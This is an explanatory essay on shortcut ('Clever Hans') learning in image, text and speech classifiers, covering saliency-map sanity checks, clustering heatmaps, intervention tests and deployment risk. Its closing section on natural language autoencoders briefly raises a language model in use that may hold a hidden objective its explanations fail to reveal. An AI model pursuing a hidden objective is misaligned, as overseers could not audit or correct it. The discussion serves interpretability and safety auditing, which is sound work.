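If the validation data share the artifact, ordinary accuracy cannot show whether a correction worked. Measuring accuracy separately for each group of images is much more informative, but someone has to know the artifact, label it and find enough images that break its usual link to the class. If there are only two such images and the model classifies both correctly, its true accuracy on that group could still be as low as about 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it classifies 45 out of 50 correctly, the plausible range is roughly 78 to 97 percent.

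Delzer and Bender could measure the effect of each correction because they had held back large test sets, with between 1,600 and 19,400 images in the balanced ones. A hospital with 1,000 images could not hold back that many. If it could collect a few hundred more that broke the pattern, it would have to divide them between retraining and testing, since the same images cannot be used for both.

When the artifact is easy to edit, as the source tag was, testing the corrected model on edited images takes less work. Staining affects the whole image, so new samples from another hospital would be more convincing than edited ones.

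Passing such a test is a reason to trust the model only on the cue tested. Each dataset in the 2026 comparison had one designated cue, and a model corrected for staining could still have been using the black bar.

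## When do heatmaps and clusters miss a shortcut or report a false one?

Developers can only correct shortcuts they find, and the heatmaps they use to find them can mislead. Some methods produce convincing maps that depend very little on the later layers of a network, which compute its answer. Even when the maps are accurate, people can overlook a cue they don't expect, and clustering can fail to group the affected pictures together.

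### Do heatmaps change when the network does?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputed the heatmap at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains its answers should change. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

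The gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it moves back through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that uses neither a trained model nor training data. Integrated gradients and input times gradient were harder to judge. In their maps, the bird in one test picture stayed recognisable after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original, which a person looking only at the bright areas could have missed.

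In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the test to LRP and found that several of its rules failed. They also made two heatmaps of the same picture with VGG-16, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". With the alpha-beta rule at α = 1 and β = 0, the maps were almost identical.

Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons. Each neuron passes 60 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40 percent to the other neuron in that lower layer. The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the left neuron, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the right.

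| Layers passed | "Cat": left, right | "Dog": left, right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

Every layer averages the relevance again, and after three layers the two explanations hardly differ. In general, the shares in each layer form a matrix without negative entries, and LRP multiplies these matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same pattern, so the last layers can change the strength of the heatmap but not what it highlights.

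Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed on 1.5 and −0.5 instead, the difference between "cat" and "dog" would double at every layer. Sixt and colleagues found that alpha-beta maps avoided the problem when α and β were large enough, but these maps were rather noisy.

To measure the effect in real networks, they started the backward pass from two random sets of relevances and compared the results near the input. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two patterns are the same apart from their strength. The two patterns stayed different under the basic rule and under DeepLIFT, a related method that compares an input with a reference input. All the other modified methods they tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99 in at least one network. These included the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1, which the proof does not cover. With α = 1 and β = 0, the median similarity was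 above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

Combining propagation rules helped only partly. When the final layers of VGG-16 used the basic rule and the layers below them used an alpha-beta rule, the final layers could make whole regions of the heatmap brighter or darker but could not bring out different details. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50.

### The reply from the developers of LRP

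In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended the methods that had done badly. They accepted that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, but argued that a bigger change does not mean a better explanation. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper or the 2019 study of Clever Hans predictors.

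Noise does very well on a test that rewards low similarity between two heatmaps. The usual measure of similarity depends on how the maps' pixels vary together. In two maps of pure noise they don't, so the maps get an almost perfect score while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage on this test.

Another reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. By a formula in the paper, if the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, random weights have only about a 3 percent chance of reversing the groups' order of influence.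 Some networks also copy signals past certain layers. In ResNet-34, one such network, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals after the team randomised a single layer.

The team then took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, blurred the 30 regions with the highest relevance in each, one after another, and measured how quickly the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found influential regions much better than the gradient methods did, the reverse of their ranking under the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a method reacts to the weights, but cannot rank the methods that do.

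This is a convincing argument against using the test to rank methods, but it does not explain the cat and spaniel maps. Both came from one intact network, so neither noise nor incomplete randomisation is the cause. Most ImageNet pictures also contain only one kind of object, so a map that highlights that object will do well in the blurring test even if it would look the same for every class.

A map can reflect what a network has learned even if it barely depends on the last few layers, because training changes the lower layers too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested the gradient and guided backpropagation on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both methods highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of an untrained network. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025)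 similarly argues that such maps represent the information a network uses in its decision, not a score for each input.

### Which findings does the criticism affect?

The three main findings of Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules, so the criticism does not affect them equally.

| Finding | LRP rules | Does the problem apply? | Evidence that does not depend on heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
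| Source tag on horses | Basic, epsilon and flat | No | Removing and adding the tag |
| Padded border on aeroplanes | Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = −1 | Probably | Changing the padding |
| Atari strategies | Alpha-beta, α = 1 and β = 0, with w-squared in the lowest layer | Yes, in principle | Recorded play, but no edited games |

The Fisher vector classifier has no long chain of layers. Its heatmap starts from the horse detector's weights, and the flat rule blurs the result only once, at the end.

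The aeroplane heatmaps are more open to this criticism, although Sixt and colleagues did not test that network. On their own, the maps would be weak evidence that the border counted towards "aeroplane" specifically. But an edge detector would not pick out a plain blue stripe, and the padding experiments measured the aeroplane output directly.

The Atari maps were computed with the rule for which the proof holds. The agents' networks had only four or five layers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the six-layer result suggests that it could be large. If so, the map for "left" would look much like the map for "right" and would not show why the agent chose one over the other. The tunnel's growing relevance during training might show when the lower layers learned to detect it, but not that the agent had begun to plan for it. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using such curves to decide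 whether an agent's weakness lies in its upper or lower layers, which would also be risky.

### Can people find a cue they do not expect?

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artifacts in three datasets: hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The artifacts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each appeared with only one class; the tag, for example, marked the hands of children before puberty.

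To find out which models relied on an artifact, the team added it to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They classed a model as spurious if more than 85 percent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for each of the three artifacts. They then compared heatmaps using a similarity index on which 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 weakly similar.

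The table gives the results for hand X-rays. The first entry in each cell is the range for the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture) and integrated gradients, and the second is for guided backpropagation.

| Question | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map show a known artifact? | Spurious model on a picture with the artifact, and an ideal map showing only the artifact | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
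| Would a picture without the artifact look suspicious? | Spurious and normal models on a clean picture (lower is better) | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |
| Is there a risk of a false alarm? | Normal and spurious models on a picture with the artifact (lower is better) | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |

The heatmaps located the tag fairly well but largely missed the blur. They also highlighted tags that a model was not using, so a highlighted tag is not enough to show that a model relies on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map of a normal model matched the ideal "tag only" map slightly better (0.76) than the map of a model that relied on the tag (0.71).

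The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Different groups saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced an answer, or scores for how much a class depended on chosen concepts. A control group saw only the model's predictions. Among people not warned about artifacts, the median rating for a spurious model was 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 without one. Among those who were warned, the median fell to 2 only for people who saw the concept scores.

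Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user does not already know what the artifact is. The ratings are a little more encouraging. People who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning gave normal models a median rating of 4 and spurious ones a 3, while the control group gave both a 4. But a rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from deploying the model.

The study did not test LRP or clustering. It cites an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) in which LRP heatmaps helped people understand an image classifier better but were of limited help in predicting its answers to new pictures. It also cites several demonstrations that someone can deliberately manipulate a model to give misleading explanations.

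### Is the information there but invisible?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures have no clear baseline. A similarity of 0.37 between a spurious and a normal model could be a warning sign, or two normal models might differ just as much. In their toy comparison, random heatmaps scored 0.965 for showing a known artifact, and ideal ones scored 1.000. The high score for random heatmaps must depend on how the maps are scaled, since Adebayo and colleagues found that random images scored close to zero.

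Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human observer with a classifier. They trained 200 networks on simple pictures of shapes, 100 that relied on a planted artifact and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell the two kinds apart. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is chance level.

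With integrated gradients on flat shapes, the score was 0.80 for a small square in the corner, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole picture. On three-dimensional shapes, all three scores were at least 0.98, even for clean pictures from classes unrelated to the artifact. A person could see nothing unusual in the maps for those clean pictures.

So heatmaps can contain much more information about a shortcut than people notice, but the experiment didn't show a practical way to extract it. The classifier needed 140 example networks whose developers already knew the artifact, and a team searching for an unknown artifact would not have such examples.

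The unplanned discovery of the aeroplane border is the best evidence that clustering can help people find an unknown artifact. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the border when they inspected heatmaps by hand, which fits the findings of Adebayo and colleagues. Clustering changed the task from noticing something odd in one map to explaining why a group of maps looked alike. It also covered the whole dataset, including the pictures with the artifact, whereas the clean-picture test assumes that the user never sees such a picture. This is a single success, though, and the artifact was visible and in a fixed place.

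### When does an artifact form no cluster?

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it finds artifacts more easily when they stay in one place. Suppose a heatmap has a relevance of 1 in the cell containing a tag and 0 everywhere else. Its distance from a second map with the tag in the same cell is 0. If the second tag is in any other cell, the distance is √2, or about 1.41, however far apart the tags are. A third map, with the same total relevance spread evenly over a horse covering 100 other cells, is only about 1.005 from the first. SpRAy would therefore link the first tagged picture to the horse picture before linking it to the second tagged picture.

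About 55 of the VOC horse test images carry a tag. If the tags were placed at random among the 400 cells, only about one in eight of these images would have its tag in the same cell as another's. Real tags cover more than one cell, which makes overlap slightly more likely, but a cue whose position varies between images, such as a rider's hat or a watermark placed by hand, might never form a cluster.

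The relevance of a tint or blur, like that of staining in tissue samples, isn't concentrated in a particular spot, so the heatmap may look much like a good model's. This may be one reason Delzer and Bender could not get usable SpRAy labels for some of their datasets.

Clustering also needs heatmaps that differ from one another. If every horse photograph had a tag in the same corner, all the heatmaps would share that feature and form one cloud, with the largest eigengap after the first eigenvalue. The VOC network that ignored the tag gave the same result. An average heatmap would immediately expose a tag shared by every photograph, so the average is worth checking as well as the clusters. Clustering several classes together can also provide the missing contrast, as it did for healthy and infected leaves in the plant-disease study.

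Very rare artifacts are also hard to detect. If each heatmap is linked to its five nearest neighbours, a picture whose tag appears in only two others must link to at least three pictures without the tag, so the small group may merge with the main cluster.

A cluster can also be distinct without having anything to do with a shortcut, as with the swimming trunks in ImageNet. If the LRP rule produces heatmaps that barely depend on the class, the clusters may reflect the pictures more than the model's decision.

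### Grouping by concepts instead of pixels

One way to deal with artifacts that change position between images is to cluster the relevance of hidden neurons, as Anders and colleagues did for some ImageNet classes. An image network applies each filter at every position in the picture, so adding up a filter's relevance over all positions removes the information about location. If a "text" filter receives a total relevance of 4 and a "horse" filter receives 1 in each of two tagged photographs, the two explanations are identical, even if the tags are in opposite corners. Similarly, adding up the relevance of a filter that responds to a colour could capture a tint that covers the whole picture.

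This depends on finding neurons that each represent one thing. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, point out that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and that hidden layers in different networks are usually not comparable. Their method, DictXAI, therefore defines concepts in the input itself. It rebuilds a picture x from a dictionary of known patterns:

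x = α(1) × d(1) + … + α(K) × d(K) + remainder

Here each d is a pattern, such as a short stroke at a certain angle, and each α is the amount of it in the picture. The method chooses the amounts so that the remainder is small and most of them are zero. LRP first gives each pixel i a relevance R(i) and then divides it among the patterns:

R(pattern j) = sum over pixels i of R(i) × α(j) × d(j,i) / x(i)

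If a letter stroke contributes 0.8 of a pixel's value of 1 and grass contributes 0.2, a relevance of 5 splits into 4 for the stroke and 1 for the grass.

Because the patterns can have a known position, size and angle, a developer could cluster by size and angle alone. The same patterns would also work for every model. Schnake and colleagues report using the method against Clever Hans effects by removing the responsible patterns from the input, so the network cannot use the shortcut through another internal route.

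Kauffmann and colleagues' frequency analysis of product photographs also suggests that the right set of concepts can reveal a cue that has no fixed location in the image.

The dictionary still has to contain something that resembles the cue. On handwritten digits, a dictionary of about 10,000 strokes defined by formula had almost twice the reconstruction error of one with 800 patterns learned from the data. Learned patterns are harder to name, however, and require plenty of data. Concepts also don't solve the problem of contrast, because an artifact present in every picture adds the same relevance to every explanation.

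### What can an intervention test settle?

An intervention test changes only the suspected cue and measures the model's output, so its result doesn't depend on an LRP rule or on someone's reading of a heatmap. If the output changes, the cue was responsible. The test can also reveal a false alarm, as when a watermark with high relevance had little effect on an ImageNet network's accuracy.

When an edit does more than remove the cue, it is less certain what caused the change in the model's output. For example, covering a tag with a grey box hides the tag but also adds a box to the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists implausible edited inputs among the common sources of misleading explanations. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their blurring test. They add that different edits give different measurements, as the six kinds of padding did for aeroplanes.

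The padding and source-tag tests reduced this uncertainty by including pictures of other classes or a second model that did not use the cue. Researchers could also retrain the network on edited pictures so that the edits are no longer unfamiliar, but the results would show what a new network can learn, not what the original one used.

A test that finds no effect is harder to interpret, because one cue can stand in for another. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two values, one for a tag and one for a hurdle, and both are 1. Removing either cue alone leaves the output at 1, so separate tests would suggest that the model uses neither. Removing both lowers the output to 0. With ten suspected cues, there are 45 pairs to test, plus larger combinations.

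An edit also cannot show whether a cue is legitimate. Adebayo and colleagues note that this judgement ultimately takes expertise in the subject. A model that passes a test for one cue may still be relying on another, as the padded border showed.

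## What do the cases say about deploying a model that scores well?

Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a Clever Hans predictor will probably fail once people deploy it, because the correlation it depends on may be missing in the real world. The argument has three premises:

- The model uses an artifact.
- In use, the artifact is rarer than on the benchmark or accompanies different things.
- The model's other cues do not make up for the difference.

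If all of these hold, the benchmark score overstates how well the model will work.

The horse experiments showed that the Fisher vector model used the source tag, and that its other cues were too weak to identify a horse in the few photographs from which the researchers removed the tag. Nobody measured how often such tags would appear in deployment, and this was a research model with no specific users. Most horse photographs surely lack the tag, since it came from one picture collection. But if the owners of that collection used the model to sort their own pictures, it would encounter tags at least as often as on the benchmark.

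Bach et al. and Lapuschkin et al. inferred the failure from edited pictures, the benchmark's own test images and, for boats, a picture of a shipwreck. Neither group reports a test on newly collected horse photographs. Their results are good evidence that the model would do worse without tags, but they don't show how much worse.

The artifact a model relies on can also disappear some time after deployment. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the pinball agent might do well until a game update prevents excessive nudging. Even a test under real conditions on launch day would not have revealed the problem.

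### How far could performance fall?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's horse photographs carry a tag, and a detector finds 95 percent of the tagged horses and 70 percent of the untagged ones. Its recall on the benchmark is

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75 percent

If no photograph in use has a tag, recall falls to 70 percent. That is a real loss, but the detector still works about as well as its score suggested. In general,

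fall in recall = (share tagged on the benchmark − share tagged in use) × (recall with tag − recall without)

A benchmark recall of 75 percent also limits how low recall on untagged horses can be. Even if the detector found every tagged horse, those would supply 20 of the 75 percentage points. The other 55 would have to come from the untagged 80 percent, so recall on those would be 55/80, or about 69 percent.

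There is no such protection if nearly every horse photograph carries the tag. Suppose 98 percent do, and the detector finds 95 percent of tagged horses but only 5 percent of untagged ones. Its recall is then about 93 percent on the benchmark, but falls to 5 percent without tags. Training is also more likely to produce such a weak detector in this case, because learning to recognise the few untagged horses improves training performance only slightly. Delzer and Bender trained networks on images in which cues matched the class 98 percent of the time, and the networks' performance collapsed in much the same way on balanced data.

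These figures hold if the untagged horse images in deployment resemble those in the benchmark. Unfamiliar breeds, poor light or a different camera could lower recall further.

False alarms are a separate problem. Suppose a picture agency prints the tag on all 1,000 photographs it sells, 100 of which show horses. The detector wrongly reports a horse in 60 percent of tagged pictures without horses and in 2 percent of untagged ones. It would find 95 of the horses but raise 540 false alarms, so only 15 percent of its detections would be right. Without the tags, it would find 70 horses and raise 18 false alarms, and 80 percent of its detections would be right.

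Recall is therefore highest in the collection where the detector is least useful. The benchmark would not reveal this if its pictures of other things had no tags. The edited picture of a Ferrari shows that such false alarms can happen, but not how often.

### A fall measured on new data

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, measured such a fall in text rather than photographs. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Headers and authors' names often reveal which group a message came from, but they don't help classify other writing. They trained a second version after removing many of these clues by hand, then tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

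| Classifier | Newsgroup test messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 57.3 |
| Cleaned | 88.6 | 69.0 |

Anyone who relied on the benchmark would have chosen the wrong classifier. The web pages were split evenly between two classes, so the original classifier did only a little better than guessing.

Artifacts probably don't explain the whole fall, since the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points. Some artifacts may have remained after the cleaning, but web pages also differ from newsgroup messages in other ways. The change in ranking is stronger evidence that artifacts mattered, because both classifiers were tested on the same new pages.

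### Does a sensible heatmap justify trust?

Bach and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to check that a classifier relies on the right features. If it doesn't, they suggest choosing another model or extending the dataset. A heatmap that highlights a source tag is a reason to hold a model back until someone has tested it, but highlighting the horse is not enough to justify deployment.

A model can use relevant features and still perform poorly. The Fisher vector model's heatmaps for sheep highlighted mainly the wool, yet the model scored poorly on sheep. Avoiding artifacts also doesn't guarantee that a model will work well under new conditions, as the cleaned newsgroup classifier showed.

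Checking heatmaps can also miss flaws, because people inspect only some of them and may overlook patterns in those. For example, the deep network's heatmaps for horses looked sensible, but the researchers at first missed its use of the padded border for aeroplanes. Some LRP rules can also produce a map that highlights the animal whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

If a heatmap suggests that a model relies on a spurious cue, confirming that one cue is enough to justify rejecting the model. Approving the model would require evidence about every cue that might change in use, and no collection of heatmaps provides that.

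### How explanations change people's judgement

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, including two mistakes, one on a picture of a wolf without snow and one on a picture of a husky with snow. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The number who trusted the classifier to work in the real world fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background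 as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier, and both of its mistakes pointed to snow. They didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so we can't tell whether the explanations just made people more suspicious in general. The participants also saw the same pictures twice, which might have helped even without explanations.

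The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later version of the wolf and husky task in which a control group saw a map that marked eye-catching regions and did not depend on the model. Every real explanation method helped people more than this map did, so the benefit came from more than just having a map to study.

Explanations can also help people without technical training. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to compare explanations from the two newsgroup classifiers, and most picked the one that did better on the web pages. Other workers improved the original classifier by marking words it should not use. Three rounds took about 11 minutes and raised accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. In an earlier study by another group, participants looked through many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing the problem.

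Explanations can also make people accept errors. In an experiment with 165 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that participants saw wrong classifications as more correct when they came with similar examples as an explanation. Trust in the system depended mainly on how many errors people saw. It dropped sharply between error rates of 3 and 30 percent and then levelled off.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a similar danger in medicine. When the model was wrong, people tended to be more confident in it and more willing to accept its errors if it gave more explanation.

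People's stated trust in a model may not match their willingness to accept its predictions. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered participants' stated trust in an accurate classifier, yet participants accepted its predictions more readily with faithful explanations than with none. They distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation they were shown.

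These studies used different tasks and kinds of explanation, so their results are hard to combine, but they suggest why Clever Hans predictors are a difficult case. If people judge a system by its visible errors, they will trust a model with a high benchmark score. An explanation will correct this if it shows an obviously bad reason, such as snow, but may only add to their confidence if the reason looks plausible.

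### Removing the object

Developers can look for hidden cues without an explanation method by removing what the model should recognise and seeing whether it still gives the right answer. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, did this with five collections of speech recordings that researchers use to develop tests for illness. An earlier study had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 percent accuracy from the silent parts of one well-known collection, and Jouaiti and Ma wanted to know whether others had the same problem.

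They used software to find the parts of each recording without speech and joined these parts together. They trained separate classifiers on the joined parts, the first second of each recording, and the full recordings. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives the F1 scores with features from wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech model. Each score is an average over the classes, weighted by class size.

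| Collection | Classifier's task | Speakers | Full recording | Non-speech parts | First second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscle control | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

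In three of the five collections, the classifier did at least as well without speech as with the full recording. Jouaiti and Ma suggest that background noise, microphones or other differences between recordings may be responsible.

The classifier could tell from silence where a UCLASS recording took place. Everyone in that collection stutters, so there was no diagnosis to predict, but picking up on the location would become a problem if patients and healthy people were recorded in different places.

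The depression classifier's equal scores of 0.74 are less alarming than they look, because they may mean that it learned little from any version of the recordings. About 76 percent of the speakers do not have depression. If the test group had the same mix, a classifier that always predicted "not depressed" would score about 0.66.

The TORGO test set contains only three people, a fifth of the dataset's speakers, so a single unusual voice or noisy room could change the result considerably. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, so the non-speech parts of the recordings may contain some real evidence of illness.

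It is unclear whether MDVR-KCL is an exception. Removing speech lowered its score to about the level of guessing, but with noise-reduction software and a different set of features, the non-speech parts scored 0.87 and the full recordings 0.73. Neither result is very reliable, because there were only about seven test speakers.

Testing a model on the first second of a recording is weaker than testing it on silence, because the first second may contain speech. About 85 percent of the TORGO and DAIC-WoZ recordings had no detectable speech in the first second, compared with only 10 percent of the Neurovoz recordings. A good score on the first second of a Neurovoz recording could therefore easily come from the voice.

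As in the skull-stripping study, Jouaiti and Ma trained a new classifier for each version of the recordings. They showed that the recordings contain usable cues outside speech, but they did not show that a classifier trained on full recordings relies on them.

A similar test might have exposed the source tag much earlier. Researchers could have used the VOC bounding boxes to cover the horses, then looked at the pictures the detector still labelled "horse". Many would probably have had a tag in the corner. The test would also have revealed hurdles, which are a more defensible cue. It would miss an artifact inside the box, such as a watermark printed across the animal.

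### What does an explanation add?

Testing a model on data from another source measures how well it works beyond its original dataset, which is what a developer most wants to know. This can reveal a fall in performance even if nobody suspects a particular cue, but it doesn't identify the cause. Removing the object shows whether there is a usable cue elsewhere in the input, but not which one. An explanation can suggest a specific cue to test.

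Jouaiti and Ma calculated Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features, for their TORGO classifier and found that the most important features described loudness. Loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker as well as on the voice, so they adjusted all the recordings to the same average level. The classifier then relied mainly on other features and still scored 0.83, about the same as before, which showed that it did not need loudness to score well.

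*Gazing into Clever Hans machines* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019), a commentary on the work of Lapuschkin and colleagues, compares these tools to watching someone's gaze. People infer much of each other's intentions from gaze, and researchers similarly want to know what a model relies on when it classifies an image.

Heatmaps can show what a model responds to without showing why, just as seeing someone look at a clock doesn't tell us whether they want to know the time or are admiring the clock. Heatmaps of Pong agents, for example, highlighted the opponent's paddle but did not show what the agents used it for.

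In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), Hernández-Orallo writes that when researchers discover that models have passed a benchmark by using shortcuts, they often replace it with a harder one. This may improve later models, but the harder benchmark can have artifacts of its own, and replacing the old one does not repair a model already in use.

### Text explanations of language models

Researchers have begun to explain language models in ordinary English, and these explanations can themselves score well. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders use two modified copies of a language model. One turns a list of the original model's internal activations into a short description, and the other turns the description back into activations. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy closely recover the original activations.

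*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares a successful reconstruction to one of Hans's correct answers, because neither shows how the result came about. If a description mentions words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is preparing to soften bad news, the mention of "sorry" may be enough to recover the activations. A false claim about the activations' purpose could then score as well as a true one, provided its wording led to a similar reconstruction.

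Anthropic's researchers removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims about the input text worsened it more than removing false ones, but removing false claims on a related subject worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right activations and rewards truth only indirectly. But the trends were noisy, and the test did not cover claims about what the activations do.

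Šekrst and Geld overstate the original horse case when they write that the classifier identified horses almost perfectly because of the tags. Its score was well short of perfect, and most of the horse pictures had no tag. Their comparison does not depend on this detail, since even a high score would not show how the classifier identified horses.

The remedy they propose is also an intervention test. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature associated with Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This confirmed that the feature played the role they had assigned to it.

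Text descriptions can guide similar tests. One description indicated that a model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The researchers advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods.

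Šekrst and Geld accept this advice but point out that checking is hardest where it matters most, because if a model in use may have a hidden objective, nobody has a record of the true objective to compare with the description. They therefore want the required evidence to depend on how serious a mistake would be. A published error rate might be enough for someone looking for ideas, but a claim about a model's purpose should pass an intervention test before it goes into a safety audit.
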